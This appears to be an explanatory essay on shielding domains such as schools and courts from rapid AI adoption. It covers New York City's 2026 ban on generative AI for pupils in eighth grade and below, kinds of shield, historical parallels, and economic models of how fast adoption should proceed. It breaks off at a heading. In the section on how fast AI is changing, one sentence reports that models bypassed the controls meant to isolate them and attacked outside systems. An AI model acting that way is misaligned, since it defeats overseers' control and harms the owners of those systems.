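# Should Some Parts of Society Be Shielded from Rapid AI Change?

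## What shielding a domain from AI means

In September 2026 New York City barred its public school pupils in eighth grade and below, including those in classes for two-year-olds, from using generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) for one school year. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the system, and the city will spend the year studying the technology's effects.

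New York's rule is a shield, meaning a deliberate rule that bans, limits or slows the use of AI in one domain. A domain is a part of social life with its own institutions and purposes, such as the courts, elections or schools. People who propose shields want to hold AI back in chosen domains so that the people there can understand the changes and accept or refuse them. They need not think AI is useless or evil.

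Shielding is deliberate, whereas many domains take up AI slowly without anyone having decided that they should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings. Hospitals often need another three to five years to put them to wide use, since regulators must approve them, clinics must fit them into their routines and doctors must learn to work with them. One could call the approval requirement a shield, because it is a rule. Nobody designed the other delays as protection, and they may disappear as soon as the tools get easier to install.

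In practice, a shield nearly always restricts certain uses by certain people and leaves much of the AI in a domain in place. Teachers in New York City, for example, may still plan lessons with AI, and the city makes exceptions for some pupils, including those with disabilities who need assistive technology. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* adds that the restrictions on pupils apply only to generative AI, so software that only finds patterns or makes predictions is not restricted.

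### Four forms of shield

Shields come in four forms, which differ in whom they bind and in what brings them to an end.

| Form | Whom it binds | What it forbids | How long it lasts | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decision | The official or body that holds the power to decide | Leaving the decision itself to a machine; tools that inform it stay lawful | No end date | A change in the law | A judge may research a case with AI but must choose the sentence |
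| Use ban | The people or organisations that the rule names | One stated use of AI | No end date | Repeal or amendment | New York's schools prohibit companion chatbots in every grade |
| Moratorium | The people or organisations that the rule names | One stated use, for the time being | Until a date or until someone meets a condition | The date or the condition, unless the authority renews the halt | New York's one-year halt for pupils up to eighth grade |
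| Speed limit | Whoever controls the roll-out | Growth in use beyond a cap; use below it stays lawful | One period at a time | A decision to raise or drop the cap | New York admits at most 50,000 high-school pupils to AI pilots this school year |

A reserved decision restricts AI tools the least of the four. The judge in the example may read an AI summary of the evidence and an AI draft of the reasons, as long as the judge makes the decision. But a busy official can sign whatever the machine produces without really examining it, which this report calls nominal approval. A use ban avoids this problem by removing the tool. For example, Taitt reported in *No AI until high school* that New York City school staff may not use AI to grade work, monitor behaviour, counsel pupils in crisis or draw up special-education plans. A reserved decision on grades would have let teachers consult a model before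 choosing the mark.

A moratorium is a temporary use ban. An authority that imposes a permanent ban owes the public a justification based on what is already known, while one that imposes a moratorium can say it doesn't know enough yet, but then owes the public an effort to learn more during the halt. New York has promised a report from a panel of pupils, parents, teachers and outside experts, with recommendations for later years. The city did not specify in its announcement what finding would justify lifting the halt, so the mayor is free to decide either way next summer.

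New York's cap on pilots fits the last row of the table a little loosely. Strictly, a speed limit restricts how much use may grow in a given period, and economists have built formal models of such limits. The city has set a cap for one year, allowing no more than five classes in any high school. But it can raise the cap each year, so the effect is much the same.

### Limiting use and pausing development

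None of these rules restricts the development of AI. New York's moratorium does not delay any laboratory's next model, and a worldwide halt to training new models would leave existing chatbots available to every classroom. In public debate, people often confuse limits on using AI with limits on developing it, perhaps because both are described with words like "pause" and "ban".

Proposals to restrain AI development have mostly aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental work. In September 2026 American lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban it permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A year earlier, the signatories of a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*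 had asked for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. This is a moratorium, since it has a condition for ending, but it restricts only the builders of AI, not its users. The institute's text also welcomes AI tools as a help with pressing human problems.

One can therefore want the first kind of restraint without the second. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) urges researchers to stop work on self-improving systems, because people might permanently lose control of the result. He also recommends spreading existing AI, whose benefits he thinks have hardly begun to arrive. The danger he describes comes from models that nobody has built yet, so keeping today's chatbots out of a school would not reduce it.

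The opposite combination also has defenders. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) points out that no single law governs how engineers build computers, but the law does punish people who use them to commit crimes. He adds that rules on model-building burden small companies that cannot afford the lawyers. His argument gives only limited support to shields, because he mainly wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws, such as those on fraud and civil rights, whatever tool the offender used. A shield forbids a use in advance, even where it would have harmed nobody, and an investor who prefers "regulating use" may well object to that.

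A third group wants both. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories range from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon, calls for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence and for limits on how AI is used. For example, it says that companies should not exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots and that AI should not replace family and friendship.

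The choice between these positions depends mostly on where one thinks the harm comes from. Limits on use don't address harm from future systems that escape control, and a halt to development comes too late to prevent harm from today's systems doing work that judges, voters or pupils ought to do themselves. Feasibility also matters, since a city can shield its own schools by announcement, whereas Ralston concedes that a pause in development needs a verifiable agreement with China. The two approaches interact in one respect, because a moratorium for study works better when the technology isn't changing. A school system that spends a year examining the models of 2026 will publish its findings when people are using those of 2027.

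### Where the idea comes from

The idea of deliberately keeping some places in society slow is at least half a century old. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler warned that people may stop coping if they face too much change too quickly. One of his remedies was "enclaves of the past", communities that deliberately restrict novelty, turnover and choice. He offered the Amish villages of Pennsylvania as a partial model. An enclave would limit access by car, have weekly newspapers, and allow radio and television broadcasts for only a few hours a day, if at all. Health care and other emergency services would still have the best technology available. People could stay for weeks or years.

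Toffler argued for such enclaves because they would give rest to people worn out by the pace of life and insure everyone else. A society that changes very fast, he thought, can make a catastrophic mistake that it cannot undo. He imagined a food additive that spreads everywhere before anyone discovers that it does damage like that of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. A community that had never adopted the additive could help the rest recover. He concluded that the larger society should subsidise the enclaves, and might even pay people not to use the latest goods.

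The insurance argument applies quite well to AI, but the rest of the scheme applies less well. Slaughter (2001), reviewing the book, lists the enclaves among Toffler's proposals for "coping", alongside counselling and halfway houses, while the control of technology belongs to a separate chapter. People choose to enter an enclave and can leave it, whereas a shield covers a function and binds everyone who passes through it. A defendant, for example, cannot choose a slower court. Another of Toffler's suggestions is closer to a speed limit. He proposes that societies introduce change in controlled stages, as prisons do when they let inmates work outside by day before releasing them.

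Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* objects that Toffler's diagnosis was wrong from the start. Gioia thinks consumer technology has numbed people, and they cannot put their devices down. If he is right, few people would move to voluntary enclaves, because hardly anyone would feel the need for refuge. Advocates of a shield would then have to base their case on harms that people do not notice while they enjoy the product, which would make those people harder to persuade.

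The application to AI came in 2023, when an essay in The Conversation, a site for commentary by academics, called for "AI-free sanctuaries". Its author borrowed the image from the churches and monasteries where persecuted people once found safety, and drafted four provisional articles:

- Anyone may opt out of AI in sensitive areas, for as long as that person chooses.
- Opting out must bring no economic or social disadvantage.
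- Everyone has a right to a final determination by a human being.
- Public authorities, together with civil society and companies, will define the areas and the groups, such as education, health and children, that need protection from intrusive AI.

The third article words a reserved decision as a right. The first two protect an individual who objects, and only the fourth protects a domain. These protections are hard to reconcile. If an AI tutor helps, the pupil who opts out falls behind, and no authority can promise that refusing will bring no disadvantage. The essay is also inconsistent about how restrictive sanctuaries should be. It says they mean stricter regulation and do not imply prohibition, yet it recommends prohibiting AI-powered internet search and facial analysis in job interviews.

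*AI Contextual Framework* (Xie, 2025), a two-page conference abstract from University College Dublin, sorts domains into three kinds of zone. In "adaptation zones", such as supply chains and machine maintenance, work follows rules and data and involves little human contact, so AI may spread widely. In "non-adaptation zones", such as psychotherapy and palliative care, AI must not replace human judgement. In the "hybrid zones" between them, AI may assist with tasks such as diagnosing patients or assessing pupils' work, but a human makes the decision.

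The scheme is useful mainly because it considers the setting before the product, but the boundaries are hard to draw. Xie puts psychotherapy off limits partly on the ground that AI cannot replicate emotional intelligence and moral judgement, so that boundary will move if AI learns to do so. It would be more stable if it were based on what patients are owed. Sensible people also disagree about where the boundaries belong. Xie would let AI support educational assessment, for example, while New York forbids teachers to grade with it. Xie leaves open who should assign the zones, by what legal means, and how to settle disputes, and asks for case studies to test the idea.

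### How fast AI is changing

AI systems' abilities have grown so quickly that any such map is provisional. In a speech published in February, a Federal Reserve governor observed that models had met or surpassed human performance in competition-level mathematics and doctoral-level science questions within a few years (Federal Reserve, 2026). Ralston notes that by November several leading laboratories had reported models that bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and successfully attacked outside computer systems. Weyl, Evans and White write in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that laboratories have also begun using models to help build the next ones.

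Use is growing too, though from a lower base than the publicity might suggest. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, so later figures form a new series. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share in that series rising by about two-fifths, from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which charts the October release, shows that the figure had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees.

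Other sources give much higher numbers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with two of them. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, and in payment records from the company Ramp, 55.9% of businesses bought an AI product in September 2026. McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from very large organisations, and Ramp's figure covers only businesses in its own transaction data. The Census series is the better guide to the economy as a whole, although it counts a firm that drafted one letter with AI the same as one that has reorganised itself around the technology.

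AI can spread through a domain's paperwork well before it reaches the decisions people most want to shield. The figure for health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same months, ahead of the average, even though diagnostic systems take years to reach patients.

### Reasons and doubts

Defenders of shields argue that people and institutions can adjust only so fast. Levy Yeyati (2026) models this for jobs in *Too fast to adjust*. Retraining programmes have limited places, so faster adoption bunches job losses together, lengthens the queue for retraining and drives some workers out of the labour force, even if the same amount of work is automated in the end. This is a model result, and company reports show little sign of the strain so far. In Census figures from the winter of 2025–26 cited by Tabarrok, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment.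 Weyl and colleagues share the worry about institutions, but they would invest heavily in training, law and civic institutions to increase society's capacity to absorb AI, rather than use a shield to slow its adoption.

Another reason to shield a domain is to gain time to learn about the risks, which is the reason New York gives for its year of study. This reason is strongest where a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with Toffler's food additive. It is weaker where a tool's effects appear only once many people use it, because people then learn little by waiting.

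The remaining reason is consent. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* holds that changes to work, society and civic life on this scale require democratic support, and that neither companies nor governments may simply decree them. It cites its own poll of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 80% preferred human control with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. The question was too general to show much about whether the same voters would keep AI out of a courtroom or a classroom.

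Shielding a domain can also do harm by delaying AI's benefits. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," a line that *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) quotes in order to criticise it. The claim is too strong to apply to every domain, since no one dies when children write essays without AI. But it may sometimes be true in medicine, and anyone who proposes a shield there has to address it.

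The other doubt is whether anyone can enforce such rules. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its pupils in the same week as New York's. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) concluded that it would be technically very difficult for either district to do what it had promised, given how quickly companies are building AI into the ordinary software that pupils use. Even a school that removed AI from all its own software could not control the phones pupils use when they do homework at home.

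## Why the speed of change can do harm on its own

Some defenders of shields claim that institutions adjust slowly and also that the same change does more damage if it arrives sooner. Someone who believes this can expect, and even welcome, AI eventually doing much of the work in a domain and still want to limit how fast that happens.

### Polanyi and the English enclosures

The economic historian Karl Polanyi made the classic case that the speed of change can itself do harm in *The Great Transformation* (1944). Under the Tudors and early Stuarts, English landlords fenced off open fields and common land and turned much of it into sheep pasture. Polanyi accepted that this was progress. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool supplied a cloth trade that employed many people. But villagers lost their homes, jobs and grazing immediately, while the new work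 came later. From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown fought the enclosers with statutes, commissions and fines.

Nineteenth-century historians judged the Crown's policy against enclosure a failure because enclosure continued. A landlord could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across his pasture. Polanyi replied that a policy can fail to stop a trend and still slow it down. He thought that whether people who lost their land recovered or became beggars depended on how fast they lost it compared with how fast weaving and other trades could employ them. He credited the Crown with slowing enclosure enough to make it bearable.

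Historians dispute several steps of this argument. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argues, against Karl Marx's version of the story, that enclosure in the sixteenth century was economically minor (quoted in the blog post *Enclosure Revision*, 2025). If she is right, the Crown had little to slow down. Polanyi also argued that nobody could count on new jobs appearing, because England did not yet have a market economy. Hejeebu and McCloskey reply in *Polanyi and the History of Capitalism* (2004) that market societies were everywhere long before the nineteenth century.

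It is also hard to show that the policy slowed enclosure. *Halting and reversing enclosure in the 1630s*, a page by the campaign group The Land Is Ours, quotes the historians W. E. Tate and E. C. K. Gonner, who describe an active policy against enclosure from about 1607 to 1636 and fines on some 600 people between 1635 and 1638. Officials did try, but nobody knows how fast landlords would have enclosed land without the policy.

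Delaying enclosure would also have delayed gains in crop yields, at least in later centuries. In *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) estimate that the enclosures Parliament authorised between 1750 and 1830 raised wheat yields by 45% in parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chances in Parliament. Their estimate for the average parish is about three-quarters lower. Land ownership also became much more unequal. They compared enclosed parishes with unenclosed ones, rather than quick enclosure with slow, so they did not test Polanyi's claim about speed.

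### A model of the retraining queue

Polanyi never put numbers on the two speeds he compared. Levy Yeyati does so for AI and jobs, holding the final amount of automation fixed and varying only the time it takes to reach it.

Adoption in his model follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, moves fastest at the halfway mark and slows again when few users remain to convert. Let a(t) be the share of eventual adoption that has happened by year t, and let k be the speed. Then

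a(t) = 1 / [1 + 9 exp(−kt)]

where the 9 reflects a starting point of 10% adoption. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.39/k years, so it takes 14.6 years if k = 0.30 and 4.4 years if k = 1.0.

Levy Yeyati supposes that AI will finally take over 35% of all labour tasks, which he converts into whole workers. The share of the workforce that loses its work each year is then

Φ(t) = 0.35 × k × a(t) × [1 − a(t)]

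This flow peaks at the halfway mark at 0.35 × k/4, which is 2.6% of the workforce a year on the slower path and about 8.8% on the faster one. The total on both paths is 31.5% of the workforce, rather than 35%, because a tenth of the automation has already happened at the start.

Displaced workers join the queue for retraining. Let U be the number of people in the queue and Z the most that the system can retrain in a year. The number who complete retraining each year is

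M = Z × [1 − exp(−1.26 × U/Z)]

The figure of 1.26 comes from the records of a federal training programme and means that a worker needs nine or ten months on average when there is no crowding. In the main case, Levy Yeyati sets Z at 2.6% of the workforce a year, which equals the peak flow on the slower path. If the queue holds 1% of the workforce, a worker takes about a year to get through. At 5% it takes about two years, and at 10% nearly four, because the system is close to its ceiling and a longer queue hardly raises its output.

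Displaced workers occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for example through disability insurance or early retirement, and they take it if it is worth more than waiting. A long queue and falling wages in the jobs people are retraining for both make waiting less valuable. Those wages fall on the faster path because many newly retrained workers arrive at once.

| | Slower path (k = 0.30) | Faster path (k = 1.0) |
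|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Total displacement, share of workforce | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same, with half the retraining capacity | 24.4% | 45.3% |

Levy Yeyati tuned the model to match a January 2024 survey, in which 8% of displaced American workers had left the labour force. The model then produced the 26% figure for the faster path. Displaced workers make up 31.5% of the workforce, so the faster path permanently removes an extra 5.7% of all workers from the labour force.

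### When the faster path still pays

A faster transition also brings the benefits of AI sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculates how large those benefits must be to cover the extra cost. He finds that, judged by market output, AI must raise labour productivity by at least 12.0% between the start of the transition and full adoption to justify the faster path. Workers who leave for good account for 8.1 percentage points of this, and time spent in the queue accounts for nearly all the rest.

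The break-even gain is only 7.2% when judged by welfare, which counts the value people get from time outside work. Levy Yeyati sets that value at 58% of the earnings they forgo, based on experiments with job applicants. He gives displaced workers no extra weight for being worse off than others. A government that did so would need a larger gain to justify the faster path.

He compares these thresholds with 2024 estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which imply gains of between 4.1% and 9.4% over ten years. The upper estimate is above the welfare threshold but below the output threshold, and the lower estimate is below both. Today's far more capable models may well bring larger gains, but they may also automate more work, which raises the welfare threshold. That threshold rises to 9.9% if AI eventually takes over 45% of tasks, and falls to 3.8% if it takes over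 only 25%.

Retraining capacity matters about as much, but Levy Yeyati has no measurement of it, so he assumes a value. In his main case, more than four million people a year can retrain successfully by all routes combined in an economy the size of America's. The federal programme whose records he uses trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. Employers, colleges and the workers themselves do much of the rest of the retraining, but these figures don't show whether the true capacity is near his assumption.

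Doubling training capacity cuts the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%, so a government could build training places instead of slowing adoption, as Weyl and colleagues would prefer. Halving capacity raises the threshold to 9.0%. At a sixth of the original capacity, however, the threshold falls back to 7.6%, because so many workers give up even when adoption is slow that speeding it up does less additional harm. Slowing down therefore helps most where a system can cope with gradual change but not sudden change.

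### Why private choices can be too fast

Firms have little reason to slow down on their own, because most of the cost of speed falls on other people. Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower path costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker's own transition accounts for 1.22 years, and the other 1.29 years are an externality that falls on everyone else in the queue.

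If a firm displaced the same worker five years later, when the queue is shorter, the total cost would fall to 1.22 years of earnings, partly because later costs are discounted. Waiting would save society 1.29 years of earnings. A firm that pays none of this cost will automate at the peak if doing so brings any profit. Even a firm that fully compensated its own worker would sometimes automate too early, because 0.83 of the 1.29 years saved would go to other people.

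*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how automation also hurts businesses. Workers who lose their income buy less, so each firm that automates shrinks the market for the others. The paper proposes a tax on automation, which would require a government to observe how much each firm automates.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion without any queue. In its model, displaced workers find new work slowly and cannot borrow much in the meantime. Automation cuts their incomes early in the transition, just when they run out of credit, and firms do not take this into account. In the model, the best speed of automation is considerably lower than the speed an unregulated market would produce, and slowing down to it raises welfare by 4%. The case for slowing down holds even if the government provides generous social insurance or has no wish to redistribute income.

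In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2023) are more sceptical that slower change is better in itself. They studied the automation of routine jobs in the United States after 1985. Only 2.7% of workers moved out of these jobs each year, so half would still be there after 26 years, and their incomes had fallen by 12% by 2000. They calculate that the government should have taxed automation technology at 10% to 12.5% in the first decade and then phased the tax out. This would have cut the affected workers' welfare loss from 6–8% to less than 2%. But they found no gain from slower technological progress, even without such a tax.

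A modest tax mainly deters uses of AI that were barely worth having, while slower progress makes every use less productive, including the best ones. Banning AI in a domain removes the most valuable uses along with the marginal ones, and it raises no money for the people who lose out. Lehr and Restrepo's work therefore gives more support to a tax on automation, or to a cap that admits the most useful applications first, than to a blanket halt.

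Individual users can also adopt AI too fast for society's good if their skills decay. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, treats the ability to handle unfamiliar problems as a stock that people maintain by diagnosing, testing and revising for themselves. Getting the answer from an AI system saves them time today but lets the stock shrink. Rebuilding it then gets harder, because learners need mentors and established routines. This creates a tipping point, which Battu's illustrative example puts at 58% of the maximum intensity of AI assistance. Beyond that point skills eventually collapse, and once they have fallen far enough they do not return even if people stop using AI. People adopt more AI than is good for them collectively because each user gets the productivity gain, while much of the benefit of a population that can handle surprises goes to others.

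Battu has not fitted the model to data, and its conclusion reverses if AI encourages people to explore, for example by giving them competing hypotheses to judge. The argument is also more about how much AI people use than how quickly they adopt it. If use ends up above the tipping point, slower adoption only delays the collapse. The remedies Battu suggests, such as apprenticeships and protected practice, would support shielding training for the long term more than slowing adoption temporarily.

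### From labour markets to courts and schools

None of these models covers courts or schools. Applying Levy Yeyati's reasoning to another domain means identifying what is queuing there and what limits how fast the queue clears. In a court, the queue might consist of new legal questions, such as how to treat a recording that may be fake or a filing that AI drafted. The limit would be the time of the judges and rule-making committees who settle them. In a school, the queue might consist of courses and exams that teachers must redesign because a chatbot can now do the old ones, and the limit would be the teachers' time and training.

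People in these domains can also give up, though they usually keep their jobs. A teacher may go on setting essays that no longer show what pupils can do. An official who cannot keep up with AI outputs may start approving them without properly checking them.

The externality carries over fairly well. A lawyer who uses AI to file twice as many motions takes up hearing time that other people need, and pays little or nothing for the delay. But AI may also shorten the queue. In Levy Yeyati's model, retraining capacity does not depend on AI, whereas a court could use AI to sort its filings and a teacher could use it to rewrite a course in an afternoon. A shield that removed those tools might make delays longer.

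His assumption that the end state is fixed is also doubtful here. A school system that buys software in a hurry may still be using it ten years later, and a court's early rulings on AI may bind later judges. Speed could then affect where the domain ends up as well as how painful the transition is. That would strengthen the case for going slowly, but for a reason outside the model.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure how much longer a court takes to resolve such questions as more of them arrive, or how many courses a school can redesign in a year. Levy Yeyati calls the missing measurement of capacity the main empirical limitation of his work, even though he studies labour markets, where governments have collected data for decades. His 26% therefore cannot be used to decide how fast a court should adopt AI. Anyone who defends a shield for courts on these grounds should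 identify a specific backlog and show that it is growing.

### Is adoption fast enough to matter?

These concerns would not apply if AI spread slowly in the places that matter most. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it does in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years, until owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around it.

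They argue that high-stakes uses spread even more slowly. They examined about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Institutions have good reason to be cautious. A widely sold tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

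Much of the data from 2026 supports them. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed American adults who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. But AI assisted with only 6.3% of work hours, up from 4.1%, and by the workers' own estimates it saved 2.2% of hours.

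The rise from 28.2% to 39.2% gives a rough estimate of k. If every worker ends up using AI weekly, k is about 0.28, close to the slower of Levy Yeyati's two paths. If use levels off at 60% of workers, k is about 0.43, still well below 1.0. Displacement may be slower than either estimate, since most people who use a chatbot at work keep their jobs.

AI use is also limited within occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of their main tasks they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but no task had a usage rate above 70%. Rates were lowest in personal services and in work that requires manual activity or direct contact with people. Bick and colleagues suggest that fear of liability may hold people back in the parts of this work that involve care or safety. Use is also limited within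 some firms. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, 34% of businesses in the bank's district said in May that only a small share of their employees used AI regularly.

There are signs that adoption could speed up. Bick and colleagues found that people who have learned to use AI for one task tend to use it for others, and that adoption at work leads to adoption elsewhere. They expect use to deepen as people gain experience. General chatbots also avoid some of the obstacles that slowed the older prediction software, since a judge or a nurse can open one without waiting for the institution to buy it. In the Census figures, use in health care has grown faster than the average.

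The objection also doesn't show that shields are unnecessary, because adoption may be slow partly as a result of existing rules. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the slow adoption in high-stakes work to regulation, including the American approval process for medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. They add that governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear.

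At the pace of the past two years, the American labour market looks more like Levy Yeyati's slower path than his faster one, so the case for slowing adoption across the whole economy depends on a forecast that adoption will speed up. But a single domain can be worse off than the average. If capacity is half what he assumes, even the slower path drives nearly a quarter of displaced workers out of the labour market for good, so an institution with little time or money to spare could be overwhelmed at today's speed.

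## Whether waiting or use teaches more about the risks

Even when a domain has enough time and money to absorb AI, people may want to hold it back until they know what it does there. This is New York's reason for its year of study. Whether it is a good reason depends on how people learn about a technology's effects. They can learn by waiting, which means finding out as time passes without using the technology more, or learn by doing, which means finding out by using it on a larger scale. A shield gives people time to learn by waiting but prevents some learning by doing.

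### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies his shorter version to AI: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

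Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

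Some technologies are easier to undo than this suggests. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, notes that governments replaced both leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants with costlier alternatives once they judged that the harm exceeded the benefit. The move from petrol to electric cars has taken far longer, although people have known for many decades that petrol cars pollute more. Refineries could stop adding lead without anyone rebuilding the filling stations. Lawmakers may also act late because legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this idea, known as the "pacing problem", to AI.

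Collingridge thought people could respond to the dilemma by preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to detect and easy to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but neglect his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. A shield can make decisions easier to correct if it keeps the older way of doing a job in working order.

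Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that early in a technology's life nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have priced a programme to monitor it. But Croy also thinks people can usually predict enough to decide where caution is worth paying for. In 1990, for example, they could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than people had been able to forecast those of the first cars.

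Collingridge's account leans towards learning about risks through use. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains it, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic and social life. If that is always true, people would learn nothing about those effects by pausing.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a reform that would last ten years. If the reform is good, it yields a benefit of 10 a year, and if it is bad, it does damage of 30 a year. The government puts the chance that it is bad at 20%, so the average value of a year is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Later years count as much as early ones, and each year of waiting uses up one of the ten.

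| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, adopt only if good | 0.8 × 9 × 10 | 72 |
| Adopt now, learn the truth from use, withdraw after a year if bad | 2 + 0.8 × 9 × 10 | 74 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt with no way back | 9 × 2 | 18 |
| Run a pilot at 5% of full scale, learn the truth, then adopt only if good | 0.05 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 × 10 | 72.1 |

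If adoption is permanent and a year of study shows whether the reform is good or bad, waiting is worth more than three times as much as adopting now. Delay gives up a benefit of 10 if the reform is good, but avoids a loss of 300 if it is bad. Waiting is still better than permanent adoption if the year of study has only a 4% chance of exposing a bad reform.

If the government can withdraw the reform, adopting now is slightly better than waiting, because the government learns the same thing and gains a year of use. But if there is more than about a 4% chance that a bad reform will prove impossible to remove, waiting is better.

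If the government can learn about a reform's risks only by using it, waiting reveals nothing and lowers the value of permanent adoption from 20 to 18. A small pilot that the government can stop is worth nearly as much as knowing beforehand whether the reform is good, provided that the pilot reveals as much as full adoption would. That assumption may be far too optimistic. If a pilot at 5% of full scale has only a 5% chance of exposing a bad reform, and full adoption afterwards is permanent, the pilot is worth 20.8 instead of 72.1.

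So a moratorium, a pilot or immediate adoption can each be justified for the same reform with the same odds, depending on whether people can reverse it and how they learn about its risks.

### The case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector in their model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, every sector using it at the time suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some cannot switch back. Society learns by waiting, because people become more confident that no disaster is coming with each year that passes without one, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

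A planner who cares about society as a whole should switch a sector to the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (cost of being stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if it is dangerous, and η is the probability that the sector will be unable to switch back. The cost of being stuck covers all the later losses from having to keep the new technology. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Otherwise the planner begins with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds riskier ones as μ falls.

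In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming, and half the sectors using the technology get stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formulas imply that only about 3% of sectors should switch in the first 20 years, by which time μ has dropped to 8%, and nearly all the rest should switch in the next 20 or so.

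Much of that slowness comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the two technologies are equally productive in the first year, so early adopters gain almost nothing. They stress that nobody knows the true values of these parameters. The example illustrates how caution can produce a slow start followed by rapid growth, but it should not guide anyone's timetable for AI.

Their most surprising result is that adoption should sometimes be slower when a technology improves faster. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the harm from being stuck with it grows faster. And when output is growing quickly, a few years' delay takes away only a small part of the total future benefit.

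The result holds only if the damage grows with the technology's capability and exceeds its benefits. In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state explicitly that the damage must be large. When they assume that damage stays fixed as the technology improves, faster growth speeds up adoption. They think the assumption of growing damage fits AI better. That seems right for AI that manipulates voters, which presumably does more harm as it becomes more persuasive. But a legal research tool that invents cases seems likely to do less harm as it improves, because it would invent fewer of them.

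### Restricting some sectors instead of taxing all

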